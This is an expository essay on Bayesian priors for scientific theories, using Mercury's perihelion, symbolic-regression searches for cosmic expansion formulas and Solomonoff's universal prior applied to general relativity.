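| 20 | 69 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 44 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 203 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 2,020 | 28 |

If general relativity were true, a measurement at least as far from its prediction as 48.9 would occur only about 0.27 per cent of the time, so a conventional significance test would reject the theory. If the rival has a prior of width 50, the Bayes factor also favours the rival, by a little more than 2 to 1. If the width is 5,000, the same measurement supports general relativity by 28 to 1, although the significance test still rejects it. This conflict is called the Jeffreys–Lindley effect.

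This effect also appears when measurements become more accurate. Suppose a new instrument has a standard deviation of 0.2 and gives 43.5, again three standard deviations too high. A significance test gives the same result for this value as for 48.9. But if the rival's prior has a standard deviation of 50, the Bayes factor is now about 4 in favour of general relativity, because a miss of 0.6 is small compared with the range of advances the rival allows.

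The width matters much less to someone who has already accepted the rival and only wants to estimate α. After Poor's measurement, the best estimate is 41.53 with a prior width of 50 and 41.60 with a prior width of 5,000. Improper priors, the limit of ever wider priors, are therefore often harmless for estimating a quantity, but they are useless for testing an exact value because in that limit the Bayes factor for general relativity becomes infinite whatever the measurement was. Jefferys and Berger avoid this problem because they had astronomical reasons to keep the width near 50. For a rival that nobody knows anything about, the Bayes factor would depend on an arbitrary choice of width.

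### What licensed the positive prior?

Jefferys and Berger report a Bayes factor so that readers can supply their own prior odds. If general relativity and the fudged theory each have a prior probability of 1/2, the posterior probability of general relativity is 0.97. If its prior is 1/100, its posterior is 0.22. General relativity predicts a single value of the advance α, 42.9, and an analysis with only two theories simply stipulates a nonzero prior probability for that value.

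One could try to justify a positive prior from the record of science. Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, treats a prior as an estimate of how often similar hypotheses succeed. He cites Abner Shimony's observation that theories seriously proposed by serious scientists do sometimes succeed, so their priors should not be close to zero. This is a reasonable argument for a positive number, though a theory can succeed for centuries, as Newton's did, without being exactly true. Shimony also concluded from this record that science is difficult, so the theories already on the list should have fairly low priors, and the catch-all, the hypothesis that nobody has yet thought of the right theory, should have a fairly high one.

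In 1900, the list of proposed explanations for Mercury's anomalous orbit included unseen matter, a flattened Sun and altered force laws, but not general relativity. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls such missing theories "unconceived alternatives". A Bayesian who had divided all her credence among the listed theories would have given general relativity a prior of zero by leaving it out. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised this difficulty in a discussion with Leonard Savage, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints from a 1962 volume. Barnard said that probabilities add up to 1 only over a complete list, and that we can never list all the hypotheses that might explain the data.

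*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) summarises Jeffreys's view that Bayesian methods suffer less than others from neglected alternatives, because a Bayesian test requires a stated alternative. This requirement helps against sloppy testing, but a careful astronomer in 1900 could have stated every known alternative and still missed general relativity.

A catch-all hypothesis completes the list, but it has no definite likelihood. Salmon points out that it includes all future theories, some of which entail the evidence and some of which don't, so estimating its likelihood would require guessing the future history of science. He recommends comparing two named theories by the ratio of their posteriors, from which the catch-all cancels out. However, the ratio shows only which theory is more probable, and both might be very improbable.

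### Taking a new theory out of the catch-all

In John Earman's account, a new theory can enter the list by being "shaved off" the catch-all. It takes some of the catch-all's probability and leaves the older theories' probabilities unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, when a new disease is discovered, part of "some other cause" becomes an explicit hypothesis about a patient's symptoms.

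Suppose that an astronomer, setting aside the size of Mercury's advance, gives 0.5 to unseen matter, 0.3 to an altered exponent and 0.2 to the catch-all. When general relativity appears, she moves 0.05 from the catch-all to the new theory, which leaves the catch-all with 0.15. She then takes Poor's 41.6 into account. For general relativity she uses Jefferys and Berger's likelihood of 0.16, and for each of the two older theories 0.0056. If x is the likelihood of what remains in the catch-all, the posterior for general relativity is

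$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.16}{0.05 \times 0.16 + 0.8 \times 0.0056 + 0.15\,x}$$

She does not know x, but she can try some values.

| Likelihood x of the catch-all | General relativity | Odds of general relativity against unseen matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.9 : 1 |
| 0.0056, like the older theories | 0.60 | 2.9 : 1 |
| 0.20, a perfect prediction | 0.19 | 2.9 : 1 |

The odds against unseen matter are the same in every row, as Salmon says, but the probability of general relativity varies by a factor of more than three. The value in the first row, 0.64, is also the probability of general relativity given that one of the three named theories is true.

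Earman objected that shaving gives theories lower priors the later they are invented. If each new theory takes a quarter of what is left in the catch-all, the first gets 0.05, the second 0.0375 and the tenth less than 0.004. He also doubted that shaving describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, avoid the shrinking priors by following Shimony's advice to give the catch-all a positive prior but no definite value. In one version they carry the unknown value through the calculation as a symbol, and in the other they make every probability conditional on the truth being on the current list. In both versions, adding a new theory leaves the ratios among the older theories' probabilities unchanged. This approach reflects what the astronomer knows, but it doesn't give general relativity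 a definite unconditional probability.

Others do assign numbers. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) considers a theory of particle physics with several indirect arguments in its favour but no direct confirmation. For each fact the theory would explain, the model includes a separate hypothesis that something else explains it. Sometimes the only alternative is an explanation nobody has conceived. The default agent gives such a hypothesis the same prior as the viability of a new, unsupported idea, and a pessimistic agent doubles it. Breaking up the catch-all this way makes disagreements easier to locate, although the numbers are still judgements about theories nobody can describe.

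Another remedy is to include every computable hypothesis in the hypothesis space from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that a "new" theory then already has a prior, and its discoverer only has to look it up.

### Evidence that was already known

Astronomers had known about Mercury's advance for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. An observer in 1915 who had already taken the advance into account gave it a probability of 1, so conditioning on it again could not change any of her credences. Yet physicists regarded the advance as strong evidence for the new theory. *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour 1980) made this problem of old evidence well known.

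Daniel Garber replied that physicists learned something new in 1915, that the theory entails the advance. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic but think this leaves out the earlier step of giving the theory a prior. On their account, the observer assigns the new theory a prior as if from before the evidence and then recalculates. They imagine a food inspector who thinks that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen and 20 per cent in a dirty one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for the clean kitchen and about one in 3,000 for the dirty one, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives contamination a retroactive prior of only one in a thousand and divides the rest evenly between the two kitchen hypotheses, its posterior is 0.86 without any further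 tests.

The calculation for general relativity above was retroactive in the same way, since the astronomer had to set the advance aside before choosing her weights. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, asks whether this means imagining a world in which nobody knows about Mercury, and he warns that a theorist can build a theory to fit known evidence. Einstein's formula had no constant that he could tune to 43, which considerably reduces this worry. Some of it remains, because a theorist can also choose between whole theories with the known result in mind.

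### How many bits single out a theory?

Einstein was supposedly asked what he would do if Eddington's eclipse observations contradicted his theory, and answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this confidence by counting bits, where one bit of evidence is a factor of 2 in the odds. Picking out one of 100 million equally probable hypotheses takes about 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that a false hypothesis passes only one time in a million gives about 20 bits and would still leave about a hundred candidates. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must already have had about as much evidence as the right equations' complexity required in order to single them out for attention. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough evidence to think of the theory and no more, so he probably had enough to be nearly certain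 of it before the eclipse.

Jefferys and Berger's factor of 28.6 is less than 5 bits, so Mercury alone would have provided far too little evidence to single out general relativity. Yudkowsky argues that luck cannot explain Einstein's success, even allowing that we remember the theorists who were right, because physicists do not propose quintillions of wrong complex theories for every right one.

That reply is strong against blind guessing, but the number of bits needed depends on the prior. If the 100 million hypotheses are not equally probable, a simple one near the top of the list may need far fewer than 27 bits, and a hypothesis with prior zero would need infinitely many. Rosenkrantz quotes the physicist Cornelius Lanczos, who wrote that anyone looking for the simplest field equations for a curved geometry arrived automatically at Einstein's. The hard part was choosing curved geometry.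 Einstein was led to it partly by observations, such as the fact that all bodies fall alike, which count as evidence in Yudkowsky's sense, and partly by a preference for certain kinds of law, which belongs in the prior.

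## Equations ranked by length: priors on formulas for cosmic expansion

A preference for simple equations has to come from the prior, because observations never narrow the choice to a single equation. Jeffreys's textbook makes this point on its third page with a falling body, an example that *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* discusses. Suppose that s = a + ut + ½gt² gives the right position at each of the times t₁, …, tₙ when someone measured it. Then

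$$s = a + ut + \tfrac12 gt^2 + f(t)\,(t-t_1)\cdots(t-t_n)$$

fits equally well for any function f, because the extra term is zero at all of those times.

Wrinch and Jeffreys had proposed a solution in 1921, in answer to Broad's result. They wanted to defend the common view that an inference from a simple law "may have a very high probability, not far from unity", as Etz and Wagenmakers quote them. The laws that scientists can state are countable, like Pruss's describable propositions, so each can have a positive prior if the priors are the terms of a convergent series. Wrinch and Jeffreys's simplicity postulate puts the simplest laws first in the series. Jeffreys later wrote that "the simpler laws have the greater prior probabilities", as quoted in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019).

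The postulate does not specify how fast the weights should fall or how to measure simplicity. Jeffreys later gave a specific way to calculate complexity, which *The stages of scientific evolution according to Dorothy Wrinch* credits to both him and Wrinch. A law is a differential equation with whole-number coefficients, and its complexity is the sum of its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. For example, differentiating the law of free fall three times removes the constants a, u and g and leaves d³s/dt³ = 0. This equation has order 3, degree 1 and a coefficient of 1, so its complexity is 5.

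This count is very hard on large coefficients. A force F that weakens as 1/r² satisfies r dF/dr + 2F = 0, with coefficients that add up to 3. Hall's exponent for Mercury, 2.00000016, gives

$$6{,}250{,}000\; r\,\frac{dF}{dr} + 12{,}500{,}001\; F = 0$$

with coefficients that add up to 18,750,001. If every extra unit halved the prior, no realistic measurement could make Hall's law credible. Yet the two large coefficients take only 47 digits to write in binary. Counting the symbols needed to write a law is a milder measure, and modern priors on formulas mostly use some version of it.

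### Formulas as strings of symbols

Suppose that the universe is uniform and spatially flat, and contains only matter and dark energy of constant density. General relativity then gives a simple formula, the Friedmann equation, for the rate H at which the universe expands:

$$H^2 = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x^3$$

Here x is the factor by which the expansion has stretched light reaching us from a given time in the past, and x = 1 today. (Astronomers often use the redshift, z = x − 1.) The constants θ₀ and θ₁ depend on the amounts of dark energy and matter.

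In prefix notation, each operator comes before the things it operates on, so no brackets are needed. Writing every free constant as θ and x³ as a product, the right-hand side becomes

$$+\;\;\theta\;\;\times\;\;\theta\;\;\times\;\;x\;\;\times\;\;x\;\;x$$

We can find where a formula ends by counting the places still to be filled, starting at 1. An operator with two arguments, such as + or ×, fills one place and opens two, so the count rises by 1. An operator with one argument leaves the count unchanged, and x or θ lowers it by 1. For the string above, the count goes 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The formula is complete when the count first reaches 0, so a complete formula can never be the beginning of a longer one.

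Now imagine a machine that prints symbols at random, choosing each of n symbols with probability 1/n, and stops when the count reaches 0. It prints any particular formula of k symbols with probability n^−k. It cannot print two different formulas in one run, because neither can be the beginning of the other. These probabilities therefore belong to mutually exclusive events, and they add up to at most 1:

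$$\sum_{\text{formulas}} n^{-k} \le 1$$

This is Kraft's inequality. It lets us use n^−k as a prior weight for every formula, however long.

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) uses eight symbols: x, θ, the reciprocal, +, −, ×, ÷ and raising to a power. The Friedmann equation has nine symbols, so its weight is 8⁻⁹, or about 7 in a billion. That is a penalty of exactly 27 bits, which 27 independent observations would offset if each favoured the equation by a factor of 2.

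The weights add up to less than 1 because the machine may never stop. It finishes a formula with some probability p. The first symbol is x or θ with probability 2/8, and the machine then stops at once. The first symbol is a reciprocal, which requires one more formula, with probability 1/8, and a symbol that requires two more with probability 5/8. So p = 2/8 + p/8 + 5p²/8, which gives p = 0.4 (the other root, 1, is wrong because the number of formulas still needed grows on average). Dividing every weight by 0.4 makes them add up to 1. The two one-symbol formulas then have 62.5 per cent of the prior, and all the formulas longer than ten symbols share about 4 per cent.

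*Laws of Physics* (2023) addresses Popper's objection that a special case cannot be more probable than the theory that contains it. It proposes treating simplicity as a guide to which statements are laws, rather than which are true, so that two statements can compete to be the law even though one entails the other. Rosenkrantz's reply to Popper also works here, because the formula θ₀ + θ₁x^θ₂ includes the Friedmann equation only when the exponent θ₂ is 3. The more general formula is shorter, at seven symbols, because the eight-symbol alphabet has no symbol for 3.

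### Priors learned from existing formulas

Equal probabilities for all symbols are convenient, but scientists use multiplication far more often than, say, logarithms. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, describe a prior that takes this into account. Symbolic regression is the search by computer for formulas that fit data. Their prior for a formula m is

$$p(m) = \exp\Big[-\sum_o \big(\alpha_o n_o + \beta_o n_o^2\big)\Big]$$

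where n_o is the number of times that operator o appears in m. They choose the numbers α_o and β_o so that random formulas from the prior use each operator as often, and with as much variation, as formulas in a real collection. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), the original collection was 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. If the sum also covered x and θ, with every α equal to ln n and every β equal to 0, the formula would reduce to n^−k.

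Guimerà and Sales-Pardo accept that their choice is "arbitrary" in a sense, but argue it is at least explicit. Leaving out the prior would treat all formulas as equally probable, and because there are exponentially more long formulas than short ones, nearly all the probability would go to complicated formulas. *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (2026) applies the method to infer which variables influence which.

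*Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (2024) reports that when operators are ranked by how often physicists use them, their frequencies fall exponentially with rank. Variables, constants, multiplication and division are the most common. The paper suggests using this pattern as a prior too.

Operator counts ignore where each operator appears in a formula, as the survey *Are you sure?* (2026) also notes. For example, sin x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same symbols, but sums of sines are common in physics and a sine of a sine is rare. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) therefore trained a small language model on 161 equations, most of them from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. The model estimates how probable each symbol is given the operator directly above it in the formula. If a combination never occurs in the training equations,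 the model uses the symbol's overall frequency instead, so unfamiliar formulas still get a positive prior.

### How many digits does a constant need?

Most formulas in physics contain constants that physicists have to measure. Sending the exact value of a constant would take infinitely many digits, so a code has to round it. Bartlett and colleagues choose the rounding that minimises the description length, here the number of nats needed to send the data using a formula. The message contains the formula, its constants and the differences between the data and the formula's predictions. The length of the part encoding these differences is minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood, so a better fit shortens the message.

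To send a constant θ, they divide it into steps of size Δ and send the number of steps, which costs ln(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus ln 2 for the sign. Large steps make the number cheaper to send, but they move the constant further from its best-fitting value. If the rounding error is equally likely to be anything up to half a step in either direction, the fit gets worse by IΔ²/24 nats on average, where I measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. The best compromise is

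$$\Delta = \sqrt{12/I}$$

or about 3.5 times the standard error of the constant. If the data determine a constant to within 1 per cent, it is about 29 steps long and costs ln 29 + ln 2, or 4.1 nats. Determining it ten times more precisely adds 2.3 nats. A constant smaller than one step is set to zero and dropped.

Rounding gives no exact value a fixed positive weight, because the steps shrink as the data improve, as with the finer and finer grids of coin biases. The code's steps also depend on the observed data, whereas a true prior must be set without them. The formula with its constants left open does have a fixed positive weight: "H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³ for some θ₀ and θ₁".

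The code uses k ln n nats for the formula itself, but n is now the number of different symbols in that particular formula. The Friedmann equation uses only four (+, ×, θ and x), so it takes 9 ln 4, or 12.5 nats, which is 18 bits instead of 27. These weights violate Kraft's inequality, because the formulas "x" and "θ" each use one symbol once and have length zero, so their weights alone add up to 2. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver would first have to know which symbols to expect. Sending a yes or no for each of the eight symbols would supply this in 8 bits and satisfy the inequality. Every formula would need the same 8 bits, so leaving them out does not change the ranking.

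Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains that ranking formulas by description length is effectively Bayesian, with a prior that falls as they get longer. A formula L nats shorter than another is e^L times as probable.

### Five million formulas for the expanding universe

Bartlett and colleagues tested the Friedmann equation against every formula of up to ten symbols that their alphabet allows. There were 5.2 million such formulas, representing 134,234 different functions. They used 32 measurements of the expansion rate from galaxies whose ageing stars serve as clocks, and the distances of 1,590 supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can work out.

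The Friedmann equation came 39th on the galaxy data and 37th on the supernova data. The table compares it with the winners, in nats.

| Data | Formula for H² | Misfit | Symbols | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | θx² (1st) | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Galaxies | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (39th) | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae | θxˣ (1st) | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
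| Supernovae | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (37th) | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

The top-ranked formulas lead the Friedmann equation by 7.12 and 4.91 nats, which makes them about 1,240 and 136 times more probable. The Friedmann equation fits better in both cases. On the supernova data its likelihood is 76 times higher, but its longer formula and second constant take another 9.25 nats to describe.

Nobody expects xˣ in a law of nature. It does well because most of the data come from the recent past, where z is small. If matter makes up a share Ω of the present density, then relative to today's value,

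$$\text{Friedmann: } 1 + 3\Omega z + 3\Omega z^2 + \Omega z^3 \qquad\qquad x^x = 1 + z + z^2 + \tfrac12 z^3 + \cdots$$

Other observations put Ω at about 0.315. If it were exactly 1/3, the two formulas would agree up to the z² term. Bartlett and colleagues think this near-agreement may be a coincidence. The formulas differ much more further back in time. At x = 10, H² is about 316 times its present value under the Friedmann equation, but ten billion times its present value under xˣ.

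To test whether the method would find the Friedmann equation if it were true, the team generated artificial galaxy measurements from the equation itself. With errors of about 20 per cent, as in the real data, the method needed roughly 1,000 measurements to rank the equation first, but with errors of 5 per cent it needed only ten. So the equation's 39th place on 32 rough measurements is about what we should expect even if it is correct. More generally, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone.

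Changing the prior also changes the ranking. When Bartlett and colleagues replaced the penalty for symbols with their language model, formulas containing xˣ dropped out of the top four on the supernova data, and the Friedmann equation rose to fourth. It was 1.72 nats behind the leader, (2x² + 1)/θ, making it about 5.6 times less probable. The Friedmann equation was not among the 161 equations in the model's training set. However, on five artificial test problems the plain length-based prior usually did better than the language model, which reflected the habits of physicists rather than those of people who design test problems.

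### Do the other formulas count against relativity?

The factor of 136 compares formulas for a single curve, so it is weaker evidence against general relativity than it sounds. General relativity gives the Friedmann equation, but it also predicts Mercury's advance and the bending of starlight, about which θxˣ implies nothing. A fair rival would have to combine θxˣ with a separate account of every other test. If it used an adjustable Newtonian law for Mercury, its advantage would fall from 136 to about 2, because the more precise measurement of Mercury favoured general relativity over such a law by a factor of about 69. That figure still leaves out the other tests and the prior penalty for the length of each side's equations of gravity.

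The curve also depends on what the universe contains. In a uniform, flat universe, general relativity makes H² proportional to the total density, so any expansion curve would fit the theory if the density had changed in the right way. If better data favoured another curve, physicists could keep Einstein's equations and revise their account of dark energy.

Mouta, Sousa-Neto and Alcaniz (2026), in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?*, searched for a formula for dark energy. They kept the Friedmann equation but let the density of dark energy change over time, and generated 361,432 candidate formulas of up to eight symbols for that change. A constant density ranked first by 6.1 nats, a factor of about 430. The third-ranked formula fitted the data slightly better, but not by enough to offset the penalty for its extra symbols. However, the data only weakly constrain how the density changed. Among the best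 150 formulas, the density at a redshift of 2.33 ranged from 0.72 to 1.81 times its present value, even though the predicted distances across the line of sight differed by less than 1 per cent.

Borghetto, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Data-Driven Discovery of a Simple Phantom-Crossing Dark Energy Parametrization*. They used a modified theory of gravity and a different set of supernovae to look for a formula for w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Of 87 formulas with four symbols, 21 gave usable results, and the team singled out w = w₀√x. It beat constant dark energy by 4.6 nats, a factor of about 100.

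That comparison gave both formulas the same prior. Mouta and colleagues' code uses ln 10 nats for every symbol, so the three extra symbols would add 6.9 nats and constant dark energy would rank higher. The result also depends on the choice of supernovae. In an earlier step of their analysis, Borghetto and colleagues found no clear preference for changing dark energy when they used the supernovae in Mouta and colleagues' study. Neither result counts against Einstein's equations, because both searches leave open what the dark energy is.

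### A different alphabet

The length of a formula depends on which symbols are available. To see how much this matters, we keep the supernova results for misfit and constants and change only the alphabet. In the table, a formula with k symbols takes k ln n nats to encode, where n is the size of the whole alphabet.

| Alphabet | Cost of Friedmann equation | Cost of θxˣ | Odds of θxˣ against Friedmann |
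|---|---|---|---|
| The study's eight symbols | 18.7 | 10.4 | 2,200 : 1 |
| The same, plus a symbol for cubing | 13.2 | 11.0 | 5 : 1 |
| Cubing instead of general powers | 12.5 | impossible to write | 0 |

One extra symbol changes the odds by a factor of more than 400. In the last row, θxˣ has a prior of zero because it cannot be written without general powers. Under a prior based on length, which laws are probable thus depends on which operations are basic, and the simplicity postulate does not specify those.

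Desmond reports a similar case from research on inflation, the rapid expansion that many cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. With a length-based prior, the best formula for the energy of φ, the field that drives inflation, was exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))), which is short but unlike anything in the literature. After he trained the language model on published theories of inflation, the best formula became θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another.

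Bartlett and colleagues rank each function by the form with the shortest description, but in a strict Bayesian calculation, every string that expresses the same function adds to its prior. The nine symbols of the Friedmann equation can be arranged in 40 ways without changing the function, because a product of θ and three x's allows 20 arrangements and the two sides of the plus sign can be swapped. The five symbols of θxˣ have only two such arrangements. Adding up the weights would improve the Friedmann equation's odds against θxˣ by a factor of 20, before counting versions that use division.

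### Beyond ten symbols

The weights n^−k are positive for every formula, but a search can cover only finitely many formulas. Bartlett and colleagues stopped at ten symbols, which in effect gives every longer function a prior of zero. They argue that this does little harm here, since the shortest descriptions of both data sets use five symbols and longer formulas are unlikely to do better. That seems right for predicting the recent expansion.

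But the limit excludes a formula that physicists believe. Radiation contributes a term proportional to x⁴, which is negligible today but dominated the early universe. With this term the Friedmann equation becomes

$$H^2 = \theta_0 + x^3(\theta_1 + \theta_2 x)$$

which takes 13 symbols in the study's alphabet. Under the untruncated prior its weight would be 8⁻¹³, or 39 bits, which good data could overcome. Desmond expects a new version of the program to reach about 13 symbols. Einstein's field equations would still be missing, however long the formulas became, because they relate the curvature of space and time to matter in general and are not a formula for one curve. To include them, the list would have to contain something more expressive than formulas, such as computer programs.

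## General relativity as a computer program

A computer program can take a description of matter, solve equations for the curvature of space and time, and print what a telescope should record. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer can handle and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A theory built on Einstein's equations can be one of these hypotheses, but only after someone has added a good deal to the equations.

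### A weight for every program

Take a hypothesis to be a rule that gives the probability of the next digit in a record of observations, given the digits so far. The rule is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy we ask for. Let K(H) be the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program for hypothesis H on some chosen general-purpose computer. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity of H. The universal prior gives H the weight

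$$w_H = 2^{-K(H)}$$

so a hypothesis with a ten-digit program gets 1/1,024.

*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) traces the idea to a 1960 report in which Solomonoff gave a string the probability 2^−N if its shortest description had N digits. He immediately ran into the problem that these probabilities add up to infinity. There are 2^N strings of N digits, and most have no description much shorter than themselves, so each length adds a similar amount to the total. Later versions allow only programs that mark their own end, as formulas in prefix notation do. The total is then at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

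Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, derives the weights by counting. He treats all strings of L binary digits, for some large L, as equally likely programs. If the instructions end after K digits, the remaining L − K digits have no effect, so 2^(L−K) of the 2^L strings do the same thing, a share of 2^−K. Short programs get more weight only because more strings begin with them. The derivation depends on the assumption that our world is a random draw from the outputs of all programs, and someone who rejects that assumption needs another reason to favour short programs.

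Programs are finite strings, so we can number them, shortest first. The computable hypotheses are therefore countable, and all of them can have positive weights. Hutter argues that this solves the problem of zero priors. Coin biases such as 1/2, 1/√2 and π/4 are computable, so they have positive priors. Uncomputable biases get zero, but we can find computable biases as close to them as we like. "Every raven is black" has a very short program, which prints the same digit for ever. The weights also depend little on how we describe the possibilities. Sorting ravens into three colours instead of two, or replacing a bias by its square root, changes the weights by at most a constant factor.

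The prior also penalises theories fitted to known results. A law with Mercury's 43 arcseconds written into it needs a longer program, because the program has to contain those digits. A law that agrees with Einstein's until a certain date and then changes also needs a longer program, because the program has to state the date. Some dates add less length than others, however. Hutter points out that this prior gives the Sun a higher chance of failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on a typical day with a number of about that size, because "2²⁰" takes few digits to write.

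### What Einstein's equations leave open

Einstein's field equations are

$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12 R\,g_{\mu\nu}+\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}=\frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The labels μ and ν each run over time and the three directions of space. Swapping them changes nothing, so the line represents ten equations. The metric, g, gives the distances and times between neighbouring events. R_μν and R describe curvature and are calculated from g and its rates of change. Λ is the cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy. On the right, T describes the density and flow of energy and momentum, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light.

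These equations are a constraint that a spacetime and its matter together either satisfy or do not. With no matter and Λ = 0, the solutions include flat space, a lone black hole and gravitational waves crossing empty space, and the equations do not make any of these more probable than another. If T is left open, the equations rule out almost nothing, because we could take any smooth spacetime, calculate the left-hand side and declare the result to be the matter in it.

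The equations therefore have no likelihood on their own. Jefferys and Berger relied on several additions to them when they gave general relativity a likelihood of 0.16 for Mercury's perihelion advance.

| What someone has to add | In the calculation for Mercury |
|---|---|
| A model of matter | The Sun is a round mass, and Mercury is too light to affect it |
| Constants | The Sun's mass, G and c, to a few digits |
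| Initial conditions, or a distribution over them | The size and eccentricity of Mercury's orbit |
| A link to instrument readings | A bell curve of measurement error around the predicted advance |

A program for a whole universe needs larger additions. Hutter lists initial conditions, a rule for how the state evolves, the observer's location, random noise and the limits of the observer's perception. In general relativity, the initial conditions cannot be chosen freely, because four of the ten field equations restrict the state at a single moment.

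Specifying the observer's location adds only about 111 bits to the program. Hutter estimates that there have been about 3 × 10²² stars, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Choosing among eight planets takes 3 more, and choosing among seven billion people takes another 33. The program also needs instructions that link the theory to readings. A Sun-centred theory needs extra instructions to convert its orbits into positions in our sky, while an Earth-centred theory does not, so the Sun-centred program is shorter overall only if it saves more bits elsewhere.

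Constants need only as many digits as the data can determine, as with the formulas for cosmic expansion. After all these additions, Hutter compares theories by the total

$$\text{length of theory} + \text{length of observer's part} - \log_2 P(\text{data})$$

The last term is the same measure of misfit as before, in bits instead of nats. A theory that leaves some observations unexplained can still be compared with others, because bits that none of the theories predict add the same amount to every total.

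### A program of 1,000 bits

If the shortest program for general relativity, with all its additions, is 1,000 bits long, its prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. General relativity reaches even odds against a rival whose program is close to zero bits long once it has predicted the data better by 1,000 bits. It needs less evidence to overtake rivals with longer programs. The table uses invented figures for three programs that predict the positions of planets. The "noise" program treats 1,024 positions as equally likely, so it needs 10 bits to encode each reading.

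| | Program | Bits per reading | Total after 100 readings | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 10 | 1,050 | 10,050 | 100,050 |
| Newton | 800 | 2.1 | 1,010 | 2,900 | 21,800 |
| Einstein | 1,000 | 2 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 21,000 |

Einstein's program becomes more probable than the noise hypothesis after 119 readings and as probable as Newton's after 2,000. After 10,000, the odds favor it over Newton's by 2⁸⁰⁰ to 1. A few thousand readings are enough to overcome a prior of 10⁻³⁰¹. Real evidence accumulates less evenly, because most observations hardly distinguish the two theories and a few, such as the advance of Mercury's perihelion, distinguish them sharply.

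A version of Einstein's theory that fails in 2050 might need a program 20 bits longer than the plain version, which would keep it about a millionth as probable as the plain version until then.

A real program would probably be much longer than 1,000 bits. Hutter's rough guess is that one could write the standard model of particle physics plus gravity in about ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. That length gives a prior of about 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁶. Hutter leaves aside some problems, including that nobody has a consistent theory combining the standard model with gravity.

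### One world, or every world with the same equations

Most people who accept general relativity believe that its equations hold whatever the initial state of the universe was. The prior of that claim is the total weight of all the programs whose output satisfies the equations, which can be far larger than the weight of any one of them.

Suppose that the equations, the matter model and the rest take 1,000 bits, and that the initial conditions take a further million bits, each of which could be 0 or 1. A single fully specified world then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹⁰⁰⁰. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such worlds, so together they have

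$$2^{1{,}000{,}000}\times 2^{-1{,}001{,}000}=2^{-1{,}000}$$

Describing the initial conditions in more detail divides the family's prior weight among more members without reducing the total. In effect, the family is one hypothesis with an even distribution over initial conditions, and its likelihood is the average of its members' likelihoods. Early observations of a planet mostly determine its position and motion. If fixing the orbit takes 200 bits of observation, a Newtonian family needs about the same number, so these bits cancel when we compare the two families.

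Which programs belong to the family is a matter of choice. It could include every model of matter or only the known kinds. It should exclude programs that switch to other equations in 2050, or inside black holes that nobody will ever visit. But the universal prior does not always distinguish these programs from the ones that belong, because its hypotheses are probabilities for readings. Two sets of equations that give the same probabilities for every possible reading count as one hypothesis. To have a credence in Einstein's equations as a claim about spacetime, including places without instruments, we would have to divide that hypothesis further, and the length of the programs that predict readings does not determine how to divide it.

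### Can a computer solve the equations?

Space and time are continuous in general relativity, and no computer can store a continuous field exactly. This need not prevent a program from expressing the theory, because a number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. The program for the exact theory uses as fine a grid as the requested accuracy requires, so a program with one fixed grid would be a different hypothesis.

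In *Computability and Physical Theories*, Geroch and Hartle (2018) ask whether all the numbers that a theory predicts for experiments are computable. They think they are for the familiar theories, where a computer can solve the differential equations step by step. They extend this conclusion to fields governed by hyperbolic equations, in which effects travel at finite speed, if an experimenter has enough control over the initial conditions. Einstein's equations are hyperbolic in suitable coordinates, and physicists routinely solve them by computer for colliding black holes.

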